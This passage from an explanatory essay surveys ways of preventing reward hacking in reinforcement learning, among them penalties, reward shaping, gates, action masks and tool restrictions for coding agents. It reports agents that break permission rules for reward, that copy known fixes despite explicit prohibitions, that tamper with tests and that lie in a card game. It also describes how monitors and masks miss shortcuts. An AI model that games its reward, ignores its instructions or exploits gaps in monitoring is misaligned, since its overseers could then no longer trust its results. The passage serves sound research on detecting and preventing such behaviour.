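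Shen used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on these tasks, with the requirements always stated in the instructions. In one comparison, the reward conflicted with the requirements in only a quarter of the training tasks. After brief training, the model committed violations that increased its reward in 18.8% of test attempts at the API task, compared with 81.3% for a model trained only on conflict tasks. After 128 updates, the rate under the quarter mixture reached 97.9% (47 of 48 attempts), so adding ordinary tasks had slowed the shortcut but not prevented it. By then the model performed perfectly on tasks where it had permission for all the requests it needed, so testing it only on those tasks would have missed the violations.

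Shen then trained models from the same starting point with a penalty of 1 for any attempt whose history contained a violation. The table compares results on the API task, and each figure is based on 48 attempts. "Safe completion" means finishing the task without a violation. "Work" is the value of the jobs the agent completed, on a scale where 1 is full work.

| API task | Untrained | Task reward only | With the penalty |
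|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, limited permission | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Profitable violations, limited permission | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work, limited permission | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work, wider permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The penalty reduced output somewhat under limited permission, as it should, because the extra work had come from unauthorised requests. When Shen widened the permission, the model trained with the penalty used most of the new allowance. It had evidently learned to stay within the limit it was given, since an agent that simply avoided outside requests would not have used the allowance.

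Part of this behaviour carried over to tasks the model had never seen. In one set of 32 tasks, the agent had to publish a finished product with up-to-date test evidence and approval, and the rules changed while it worked. The model trained on task reward alone completed 53.1% of attempts safely, less than the untrained model's 67.2%. The model trained with the penalty reached 89.1%. Both trained models did all the real work, so they differed only on the check for violations.

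The model trained without the penalty broke a requirement in 30 of 64 attempts, but only 6 of those violations were profitable, and so shortcuts in the strict sense. The other 24 look more like neglect of rules that training had never rewarded the model for following. The penalty also helped less when the tasks combined changing evidence with changing permission to use an outside service, raising safe completion only from 45.3% to 56.3%.

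Shen's penalty works on any violation that the program records, and the program records everything the agent can do. Most real systems have gaps in their logs, so the same penalty could teach an agent to break the rule in a way that leaves no record. A fixed penalty is also the same for one unauthorised request as for ten, so once an agent has exceeded the limit, it gains by exceeding it as far as it can.

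### Why a late penalty undoes only part of the habit

Shen also took a model that had learned to take shortcuts and continued training two copies of it, one with the penalty and one without. On the API task, the copy without the penalty broke a requirement in 44 of 48 attempts, and the copy with it did so in 34. Results on two other tasks were similar (43 without the penalty and 31 with it on one task, 46 and 35 on the other). In the earlier comparison, a model trained with the penalty from the start broke a requirement in only 4 of 48 attempts at the API task, though on a different selection of cases.

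GRPO compares attempts within a group, which probably explains much of this. If all eight attempts in a group break a requirement, they all lose 1, the average also falls by 1, and the penalty has no effect on the update. This would happen in about half of all groups at a violation rate of 44 in 48, and in about 84% at 47 in 48. The real figures would be higher if violations cluster in particular tasks.

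When no attempt in a group complies, training can even strengthen the shortcut. The attempts still differ in task reward, so the violation with the highest reward scores above average and is reinforced. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) derives a similar effect for length penalties. When two answers are both wrong, the shorter one gets a positive advantage, and weakening the penalty does not shrink that advantage because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group.

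In the maze, suppose the designer sets a penalty of 6 on C and trains without discounting. If all eight attempts go through the gap, each earns 4, so GRPO leaves the policy unchanged. If one attempt goes round the wall instead, it earns 10, and GRPO reinforces it strongly, as it does any lone success. The penalty is large enough in both cases, but it can change the policy only if the agent sometimes tries the intended route. A designer who adds a penalty late may therefore also need to supply examples of that route or force the agent to try it, as Wang and colleagues did with neglected cards.

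### Shaping that leaves the best route unchanged

The designer might add a reward for progress along B instead of penalising C. Researchers call this reward shaping. It is useful when the real reward comes only at the end of a long task, but it can also change which behaviour is best.

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) give the example of a bicycle on a short track. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To help the agent learn, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this indefinitely. In a 1998 simulation by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, an agent similarly rode in circles because they rewarded it for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away.

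The repair is to take back the bonus when the agent undoes its progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. Each move from s to a new state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the bicycle's track and no discounting, a move forward still gives a reward of 2, but a move back gives −4. Going forward and back therefore gives a total of −2, the same as before the designer added shaping.

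The theorem states that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. On a route of d steps, the potential of every state in between cancels out, because the agent collects it on arrival and returns it on departure. The extra return over the whole route is

γ^d × Φ(exit) − Φ(entrance)

If the exit has a potential of 0, only −Φ(entrance) remains, which is the same for every route. With an entrance potential of 2, C's value falls from 7.74 to 5.74 and B's from 3.77 to 1.77, so C is still ahead by 3.96. Assigning a potential of 1,000 to the far end of the wall would not change this difference.

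Potential-based shaping lowers the long-term value of every action in a state by the same amount, the state's potential Φ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other shaping, apart from rescaling the rewards, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer can assume something more about how the environment works.

Potential-based shaping cannot remove a shortcut that the base reward makes optimal, and it can help the agent find one. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, since this would make learning easy. In the maze, the best policy goes through the gap, so the ideal potential leads the agent straight to the gap.

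A potential that favours B would have a different effect on learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for certain learners, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as adding the potentials to the initial value estimates and learning without shaping. Shaping could therefore lead the agent to try the long corridor first. The agent might then keep to B if it stopped exploring, but if it continued to explore, it would eventually discover that C gives more reward.

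The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), every state that ends an episode must have a potential of zero when episodes have a finite length. If the maze designer forgot this and gave both doors a potential of 10, A would be worth 8.15 again, C 15.09 and B 7.36, ignoring the entrance term, which is the same for all routes. The mistake would restore a reward to the removed route and nearly double C's lead over B.

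*Length Value Model* (2026) adds that the shaping must use the same discount factor as the main reward, and that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the guarantee to changing potentials in 2012, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) stresses that their result needs a particular structure and does not cover arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

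Many designers use shaping rewards that are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that exact potentials are rarely available in complex environments such as websites, and uses looser progress rewards because they help agents learn. In some systems, including Text2Reward and Eureka, a language model writes the reward program. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that these rewards can change the optimal policy when the language model misunderstands the task.

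### Rewarding a waypoint too well

A bonus that is not potential-based can give the agent a reason never to finish. Suppose the maze designer puts a sensor at the far end of the wall, on step 12 of route B, and gives the agent a bonus for every step it spends there. The quickest way to the sensor is through the gap and back along the corridor, which takes 8 steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, a bonus below about 0.55 is too small to draw the agent away from C. With a larger bonus, the agent's best choice is to take this path to the sensor and stay there indefinitely, so no bonus of any size makes B the best route.

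The designer could give the bonus once per episode. The bonus would then have to exceed 6.97 for B to score higher than C, but it would also create a new shortcut. An agent could reach the sensor through the gap, touch it from behind and return to the far door in 16 steps. With a bonus of 7, this walk is worth 9.52, compared with 7.76 for B and 7.74 for C. The sensor was a reliable check when it carried no reward, because the agent only had a reason to visit it on the way round the wall.

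Marklund and colleagues proved that a small error in the reward can cause this kind of failure. Their example has an ordinary state with no reward, a waypoint with a reward of −1 and a goal with a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a long time in the ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose a designer mistakenly gives the waypoint a reward of M ÷ 20. If returning to the goal takes about 50 steps, the goal yields only about M ÷ 50 per step, so the agent collects more reward by staying at the waypoint. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

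Their theorem covers rewards that mix a state's own value with the value of what it leads to. For any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, the failure occurs if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. They expect similar problems in environments where the agent can't often reach the highly rewarded states but can easily return to low-reward states that are useful as steps towards them. A maze whose episodes end at the door meets the first condition, and a sensor the agent can stand on meets the second.

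Experts make this mistake too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experts to write rewards for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the goal was to keep it fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A designer might naturally add a reward for having drunk, but if the agent gets as much reward for being hungry and not thirsty as for being fed, its best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. In the study, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended.

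Booth and colleagues traced some of these errors to the way people think about rewards. The experts tended to rate how good each situation was compared with the others, whereas the agent adds up rewards over time. The agent can then collect more reward by staying in a mildly good situation than by briefly reaching a very good one. Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had tuned their reward so closely to one algorithm or its settings that it worked less well with others. A penalty that works only at one discount factor has the same problem.

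Before training, a designer can check whether a waypoint is over-rewarded by calculating how much reward the agent would collect by staying there until time runs out. Giving each bonus only once limits that total, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers.

### Paying only for correct results

Another way to keep a bonus from replacing the task is to pay it only when the agent also completes the task correctly. Designers call this condition a gate. Verma used one to repair the search agent that had earned its behavioural rewards even on wrong answers. The new reward was

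F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (grounding + search cost + repetition + malformed calls)

F1 is the score for the answer, and the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The terms in brackets, some of which are deductions, are scaled to zero when F1 is 0, to 31% of their size when it is 0.5 and to 73% when it is 1. The agent can no longer earn more reward by improving these terms at the expense of the answer. But the deductions are also zero when the answer is wrong, so an agent that is going to fail anyway has no reason to limit its searches.

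*H²R* (2026) compares reward gates of different strengths for training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. A correct answer earned a reward between 0.6 and 1, depending on a score for its intermediate steps. With the strict gate, a wrong answer earned nothing.

| Credit for the steps of a wrong answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers with high step scores |
|---|---|---|
| None (strict gate) | 45.65% | 0.0% |
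| Reduced (soft gate) | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| Full (no gate) | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The order is as expected, but the accuracies are all multiples of 1/46, which suggests a small test set in which a few problems account for the differences. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports a similar benefit for rewards that encourage short answers. When the researchers gave these rewards only for correct answers, the model became more accurate and more concise than when wrong answers could also receive them.

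A gate does not stop the agent from adding unnecessary steps to a correct attempt. *LexiHorizon* (2026) rewards a search agent for effort by adding 0.5% of its answer score for each tool call, up to 30 calls. An agent that needs only one search can therefore make 29 unnecessary ones and raise its reward by more than 14%. The cap limits this gain, and the reward also includes a penalty for repetitive attempts.

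Gates can also penalise legitimate work by accident. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer of no more than median length, 0.5 for a longer correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers in a group are correct, half of them short. The group's average reward is 0.56, so the long correct answers score below average and training makes them less likely. When half the correct answers are short, this happens whenever at least 11 of the 16 are correct. The model's performance declined because training was suppressing valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. The fix removed the negative signal for long correct answers but kept it for wrong ones.

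In the maze, the designer could give the reward of 10 at the far door only if the agent has passed the sensor at the end of the wall. C would then earn nothing, well below the 4.88 it needs. But the 16-step walk that touches the sensor from behind would still earn the reward, and its value of 4.63 would be higher than B's. To prevent this, the designer would have to use two sensors and check that the agent passes them in the right order.

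This illustrates the main limit of a gate, its need for a reliable check of correctness. If a grader accepts a shortcut as correct, the agent passes the gate and receives the bonuses as well.

### Judging each tool call

Checking the answer reveals little about the steps that led to it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool because the reward requires it and then guess the answer anyway. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must show repeated attempts to fix a program and can satisfy a language-model judge by running the same test several times. To discourage this, the paper adds checks for empty and repeated commands. Each step scores −1 if it fails a check and 0 otherwise, so the agent earns no reward for passing.

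*Spurious Tool Use* applies a similar penalty to unnecessary tool calls. The researchers trained agents on 500 factual questions, which usually need a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually need a Python interpreter. They attached an irrelevant label, such as a fake web-index number, to every factual question. In a test, they added the same label to maths problems.

With the fake index number, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of school maths problems, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without it. An ordinary reward does nothing to prevent this, because the agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. (A needless search is not a shortcut in the sense used here, since it skips nothing, but the same reward can be used against calls that a designer has forbidden.)

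The agent formed the habit only for the tool it had learned to use well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on maths hardly changed. When the researchers attached code-related labels to the maths problems instead, the agent did not start running Python much on factual questions.

A second language model was used to remove the habit by checking every tool call. It received the question, the tool and the agent's input, and assessed whether a competent model could have answered without the call. Each call it judged unnecessary reduced the reward by 0.5, while a correct final answer added 1. Searches on the labelled maths problems fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy on them rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. On harder maths problems, searches fell from 22.6% to zero and accuracy rose slightly.

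This method depends on how accurately the judge identifies unnecessary calls. A correct answer with two calls marked unnecessary earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer with no calls, so an agent trained with a strict judge could learn to guess. Suppose one search raises the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points. Searching is still worthwhile if the judge wrongly penalises fewer than 60% of such searches. If the search adds only 5 points, that limit falls to 10%. An agent might also learn to phrase its inputs so that unnecessary calls look necessary.

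### Changing the weights after training

*Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) presents a method that lets the designer change the reward without further training, which the earlier methods require. The agent learns a separate value for each part of the reward and chooses actions using a weighted sum of these values. The designer can adjust the weights. If a part's weight is 0, the agent ignores that part, and if the weight is negative, the agent treats it as a penalty.

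They tested the method on lying in *Coup*, a card game. Each player holds two hidden cards that permit certain actions, but may claim to hold other cards. An opponent who doubts the claim can challenge it, and whoever is wrong loses a card. The last player with any cards wins. The agent learned four values for every action, one for each type of reward: 10 for winning, and 1 each for a successful lie, a successful challenge and tricking an opponent into a mistaken challenge.

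During training, only winning had a weight above 0, but the agent still learned the other values. The researchers then changed the weight on lying and had the agent play 5,000 games at each setting. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of its actions were lies, and it won less often as the weight increased. With negative weights, lying fell to nearly zero and the agent won almost as often as before. The pattern was similar against a tougher set of opponents.

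Keane and colleagues suggest that lying is useful in only a few situations in *Coup*, so an agent that stops lying has few decisions to change. An agent could lose much more if its usual success depends on the forbidden step. Suppose the maze agent has learned route C and stores separate values for reaching the exit and for using the gap. At the entrance, the first step towards the gap has an exit value of 7.74 and a gap value of 0.90. If the designer now gives the gap a weight of −10, this step is worth 7.74 − 9.03 = −1.29. Route B starts with the same step, but the stored values are for an agent that goes through the gap afterwards. The agent would therefore leave by the near door for a reward of 0, which is route A again.

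Training with the new weight would correct these values. The researchers proved that a simple version of their method learns the best policy for the weights it trains with, but the proof does not cover weights the designer changes later.

The method also needs a clear record of the unwanted behaviour. In *Coup*, a program can check whether a player holds the card they claim. The agent's value for lying counted only successful lies, so even with a negative weight, only the risk of losing the game directly discourages a lie that an opponent will probably catch.

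Strategy masking works with agents that choose actions by comparing learned values. The researchers don't yet know how to extend it to methods that train a policy directly, such as PPO and GRPO. A negative weight also makes an action less attractive without ruling it out, as an action mask would, so the agent will still lie if the expected gain is large enough.

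## How can action mapping put a shortcut out of reach?

A reward change leaves the gap in the wall open and tries to make it unprofitable. The designer of the maze can also stop the agent from going through the gap at all, by placing a rule between the policy and the maze:

executed action = f(state, policy's output)

Action mapping, in the general sense, means any rule f that processes the agent's actions before they take effect in the maze. The agent learns about the maze only through these processed actions, so a rule that forbids the step through the gap blocks route C and affects learning in the same way as bricking up the gap.

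"Action mapping" is also the name of a particular method that learns f in advance. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) tests it on a simulated robot arm and a simulated aircraft. Three simpler kinds of rule are more common.

### Choosing the controls

The designer can give the agent fewer controls. Suppose the gap has a low sill, so the agent has to jump to get through. If the designer removes the jump action before training, the policy has no output for it, so C is closed.

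Researchers who train agents on games often remove controls, usually to speed up learning. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki measured the effects in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game, agents that could move backward learned more slowly, probably because random backward moves cancelled forward ones. In two of four *StarCraft II* exercises, agents did better with only the commands they needed. But in the harder *Doom* scenarios, agents with more buttons did better. Across six Atari games, the choice of controls made little difference on average.

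They also tested merging controls, so that each combination of buttons becomes one choice. This had no clear benefit, and the number of choices doubles with each on-off button, so ten buttons give 1,024. They advise starting with only the necessary controls and adding others later if the agent can learn. Adding a control back may reopen a shortcut, so the designer would need to repeat the route audit each time.

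*Automatic Action Space Specification for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Games*, by Volokh and Halfond, presents a program that analyses a game's code to find which inputs have an effect and when. For example, it can find that a character can jump only while standing on the ground. In most of the seven games tested, agents trained with PPO on these controls scored significantly higher than agents given a generic keyboard and mouse, and about as high as agents with hand-picked controls. This method would not close the gap in the maze, because the program includes any action the code allows, even one the designer allowed by mistake.

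### Masking an action

An action mask forbids an action only in certain states. Suppose the agent stands beside the gap, where it can jump through, go left along the long corridor or go right towards the entrance. The policy gives these actions scores of 2, 1 and 0. To turn scores into probabilities, it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

| Action | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability | Probability with the jump masked |
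|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Left | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Right | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The mask replaces the jump's score with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before this calculation. The jump's probability becomes practically zero, and the probabilities of the other two actions rise while keeping the same ratio to each other.

With C closed, B is the best route left, worth 3.77 with a discount factor of 0.95. But B is still hard to find, because masking one wrong choice only improves a random agent's chance of completing B from about one in a million episodes to one in 500,000. The agent may therefore persist with A or wander.

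The mask also changes what the agent learns. If the agent goes left and earns more than expected, an ordinary update raises the score for left and lowers the other two, the jump most of all. With the mask, the update lowers only the score for right and leaves the jump's score unchanged. Huang and Ontañón (*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, 2020) proved that this is still a correct policy-gradient update for the masked policy. The update has to use the masked probabilities. When they used the mask to choose actions but ignored it in the update, agents on the largest map needed 49% of their training time to solve the task, compared with 18% when the update also used the mask.

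The main experiment compared masks with penalties in a simple strategy game, in which the agent earns up to about 40 points by collecting resources. Before each action, the agent must select a unit by its position on the map. Usually only two positions are valid, so larger maps offer many more invalid choices. The penalty column gives the best average score from four penalty sizes, between 0 and 1 point per invalid action.

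| Map | Chance that a random selection is valid | Score with a mask | Best score with a penalty | Score after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, penalised agents learned to avoid invalid actions but hardly ever collected anything. A penalty of 1 point failed even on the smallest map.

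*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such failures. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the agent can descend only at a staircase. An agent without a mask tries to descend in many other places and gains nothing, so training lowers the score for descending. The network uses the same parameters everywhere, so the score falls at staircases too. Within 50 million frames, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 2.3% to less than 0.01%.

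A penalty for jumping at the gap could spread in the same way. If route B also had a step to jump over, the agent might stop jumping there too. Masking the jump only at the gap avoids this, whereas removing the jump altogether would close route B as well as route C.

### Replacing or projecting an action

A designer can mask individual actions only if there is a list of them. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so the designer needs a rule that checks each proposed action and changes it if it is forbidden. Replacement substitutes a fixed safe action, such as standing still. Resampling draws new actions from the policy until one is allowed. Projection uses the allowed action nearest to the proposed one.

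Suppose a robot facing an obstacle may steer at 20° to 60° to pass on one side or at 100° to 120° to pass on the other. Projection replaces a proposal of either 5° or 15° with 20°, so the agent can't learn from the difference between them. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of projection and adds that projection crowds actions at the edge of the allowed range. A small error in the rule also does the most harm at that edge.

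### The method of Theile and colleagues

The method called action mapping gives the agent a new set of controls that produces mostly allowed actions. It requires a feasibility model, a program that judges whether an action in a given state would break a constraint. Training then has two stages:

1. A first network, the feasibility policy, receives a state and a code, and turns them into an action. It trains on randomly generated situations, without any task reward, until evenly spread codes produce evenly spread allowed actions.
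2. A second network, the objective policy, learns by ordinary reinforcement learning which code to choose in each state.

For the steering robot, the code could be a number from −1 to 1. Codes below 0.33 would produce angles from 20° to 60°, and codes above it would produce angles from 100° to 120°. Changing the code from 0.32 to 0.34 would take the robot from one side of the obstacle to the other. An agent that chose angles directly would have to cross 40° of forbidden values to make the same switch.

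Theile and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, training three agents for each set-up. In the first, a robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target position among up to 20 obstacles. In the second, an aircraft that could not stop or turn sharply had to collect 10 targets while avoiding 30 obstacles. In both tasks, the episode ended if the agent broke a constraint.

The feasibility model for the arm was exact. Agents that used action mapping or projection learned much faster than ordinary PPO, and action mapping finished slightly ahead of projection, with fewer violations. Replacement alone made learning very slow at first, probably because the rule replaced most proposals with no movement. Replacement combined with action mapping gave the best results and no violations.

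The feasibility model for the aircraft was approximate because it checked only 64 points along each planned curve. The gap between the methods was wider with the aircraft. The ordinary agent always ended its episodes by breaking a constraint. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty for violations during training, reduced violations slightly but hardly learned to collect targets. Projection did better than the Lagrangian method, and action mapping did best.

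| | Arm: training time | Arm: time per decision | Aircraft: training time | Aircraft: time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 11.6 hours | 0.87 ms | 13.0 hours | 1.33 ms |
| With projection | 23.5 hours | 6.70 ms | 22.0 hours | 8.06 ms |
| With action mapping | 16.8 hours | 1.45 ms | 16.3 hours | 2.28 ms |

The times per decision are for each method's fastest hardware setup. The training times for action mapping include 5.5 and 3.3 hours for the first stage.

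The method depends on the quality of the feasibility model. When the model checked only 4 points along the aircraft's curve, the agent did little better than an ordinary one. Checking more than 32 points brought no significant improvement. The learned map also produces some forbidden actions, so it offers no strict guarantee. *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the method to drones, repeats this warning. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) instead calculates the map exactly, which gives strict guarantees. It leaves irregular or disconnected allowed sets to learned maps.

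The experiments by Theile and colleagues used only physical constraints, such as collisions and joint limits. None concerned a shortcut, and there appears to be no published test of the method against one. By inference, if the feasibility model marked the step through the gap as forbidden, the same two stages should produce an agent that rarely takes it. The model would also need enough information to detect the violation. For the rule "pass the first sensor before the second", the state would have to include which sensors the agent had already passed.

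### Tool permissions for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by writing text and can write the same command in many ways. Designers therefore usually limit what happens when a command runs, instead of changing word probabilities.

Much of this work concerns agents that repair bugs in real software. The official repair is often already available in the project's version history or online. The designer requires the agent to work out the repair itself, but an agent that copies the official one also passes the tests.

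Telling the agent not to copy does not reliably stop it. *AuraForge* (2026) describes 5,174 runs in which the instructions explicitly prohibited retrieving the existing solution. The agents retrieved it anyway in 16% of runs, and one model did so in 40%.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) disables the version-history commands and allows network connections only to listed services. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes rules that check each tool call before it runs. A blocked call returns an explanation, so the agent can continue by another method. This resembles replacement, with a message in place of the forbidden action. In *Maco-RL* (2026), the environment isolates and restores protected test files, so an agent's changes to them can't affect its score.

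### Shortcuts that a restriction misses

A rule can block only the shortcuts it detects. In preliminary experiments for *AuraForge*, the researchers hid the parts of the version history that contained the solution, but agents continued to exploit the rest. A feature usually develops through many small changes by different people, so the remaining history still held useful pieces, and the researchers then removed all of it. Rules based on observed shortcuts, such as those in *IQuest-Q1*, can likewise miss shortcuts that no one has observed yet, as with the exploits that survived earlier patches.

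A shortcut may also consist entirely of allowed actions. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that suspected a bug was already fixed in a later version of the software and queried the package manager for existing versions. Programmers make the same query for ordinary reasons. The *StarCraft II* agents that let enemy shields recharge also used only moves that the game requires, so no mask on single actions could have stopped them without also stopping normal play.

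Sometimes the shortcut is to skip a step. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained, for example, stopped using their search tools. A designer could mask the final answer until the agent has searched at least once, but the agent could then make one pointless search and answer as before.

Broader restrictions miss fewer shortcuts but are more likely to block the intended route. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a compromise for coding agents. The designers removed future fixes from the version history but kept the labels of earlier versions, because some projects need them to build correctly. They also scanned complete attempts for signs that an agent had retrieved the solution from elsewhere.

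### When the mask comes off

An agent trained behind a mask may later run without one, for instance because the real system cannot calculate which actions are allowed. In the maze, the mask leaves the jump's score at 2. Suppose training then raises the score for left from 1 to 4 and lowers the score for right from 0 to −3. With the mask, the agent goes left 99.9% of the time. If the designer removes the mask, it jumps through the gap 12% of the time. (This treats the three scores as separate numbers. In a neural network, training on other states could move the jump's score up or down.)

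The last column of the strategy-game table shows how much performance can depend on a mask. Without the mask, Huang and Ontañón's agents kept 84% of their score on the smallest map but only 43% on the two largest. In the Craftax experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues, the average return of the strongest type of network fell from 45.6 to −0.9 without a mask.

Training the network to also predict which actions were valid largely fixed this problem. When the network used its own predictions in place of the mask, its return was 43.2, about the same as the 43.9 of an agent trained without a mask. This training requires correct labels, so the designer would still have to know which actions to forbid.

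The masked actions in these two experiments were useless, whereas a shortcut can succeed. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a more direct test. Throughout the training of a 32-billion-parameter coding model, the environment blocked attempts to extract solutions with version-history commands. The researchers then allowed the commands and tested the model on 500 software problems.

| Version of the model | Solved with the commands blocked | Solved with them allowed | Problems with a shortcut attempt | Share of those solved |
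|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples only | 57.8% | 57.0% | 51 | 56.8% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 61.4% | 58.4% | 28 | 57.1% |

Both versions attempted the shortcut once it was available, but it did not help them. The researchers suggest that the model had never learned to use it well, because every attempt in training had failed. The drops of 0.8 and 3.0 points are small enough to be chance. The models were also frozen during the test. If training had continued with the commands allowed, successful attempts would have earned a reward, and the model could have improved at them.

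### Combining restrictions with reward changes

A mask can be seen as the limit of an increasingly large penalty. *VAM* (2026), a study of a language model that plays chess, gives the model a set of allowed moves and ends the attempt with a fixed penalty if it chooses any other move. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy never chooses a forbidden move. With a mask, the designer does not have to work out how large a penalty is needed, or whether it will still be large enough if the discount factor changes.

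*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues that penalties are a poor way to teach an agent which actions are allowed. Whether an action is allowed is fixed, while rewards vary by chance, and a penalty combines the two in one number. The strategy-game results support this argument for settings where most actions are invalid.

A penalty can change behaviour even in environments without an action mask. Khalifa and colleagues penalised test tampering while training a 7-billion-parameter model on their arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on two other sets of programming problems. As they increased the penalty, the hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on the other. If a mask is used only during training, the agent never experiences the forbidden action earning less reward, so there is less reason to expect the mask's effect to carry over to other environments.

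The best evidence for using both comes from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team. The team had already removed future repairs from the version history and switched off the network for tasks that did not need it. Its model solved 60.0% of training tasks overall. Attempts in which it searched the version history succeeded slightly less often (56.6%), so that shortcut no longer seemed to help. But in 4.3% of attempts the model retrieved a ready-made solution in some other way, and 72.3% of these succeeded.

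The team then added a monitor that checked the commands, network use and file changes in each attempt, and reduced the reward for suspicious attempts. A second agent periodically reviewed recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut and added any it found to the monitor's list. The figures below are averages over three sets of test problems.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
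| Solved without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Solved with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total that passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, so a designer looking only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. The same monitor determined both which attempts were penalised and which were counted as shortcuts, so any shortcuts it missed appear in the first row, and the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

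These results suggest using a restriction to block a step that a program can recognise in advance and that the intended route never needs, such as the jump through the gap. They suggest changing the reward instead when the behaviour can be recognised only from the whole attempt, as with a package query followed by a copied repair. If a single violation would do serious harm, the restriction should also stay in place after training, because an agent has to commit violations before it can learn from a penalty.

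A temporary mask might also make a late penalty work in a GRPO group whose attempts all go through the gap, where the penalty otherwise has no effect. The designer could mask the gap in half of the attempts. Masked attempts that reached the far door by route B would then earn more than the penalised attempts, so training would reinforce B while the unmasked attempts still incurred the penalty on C. None of these studies tested this combination, and the designer would still need to check the agent's behaviour without the mask.
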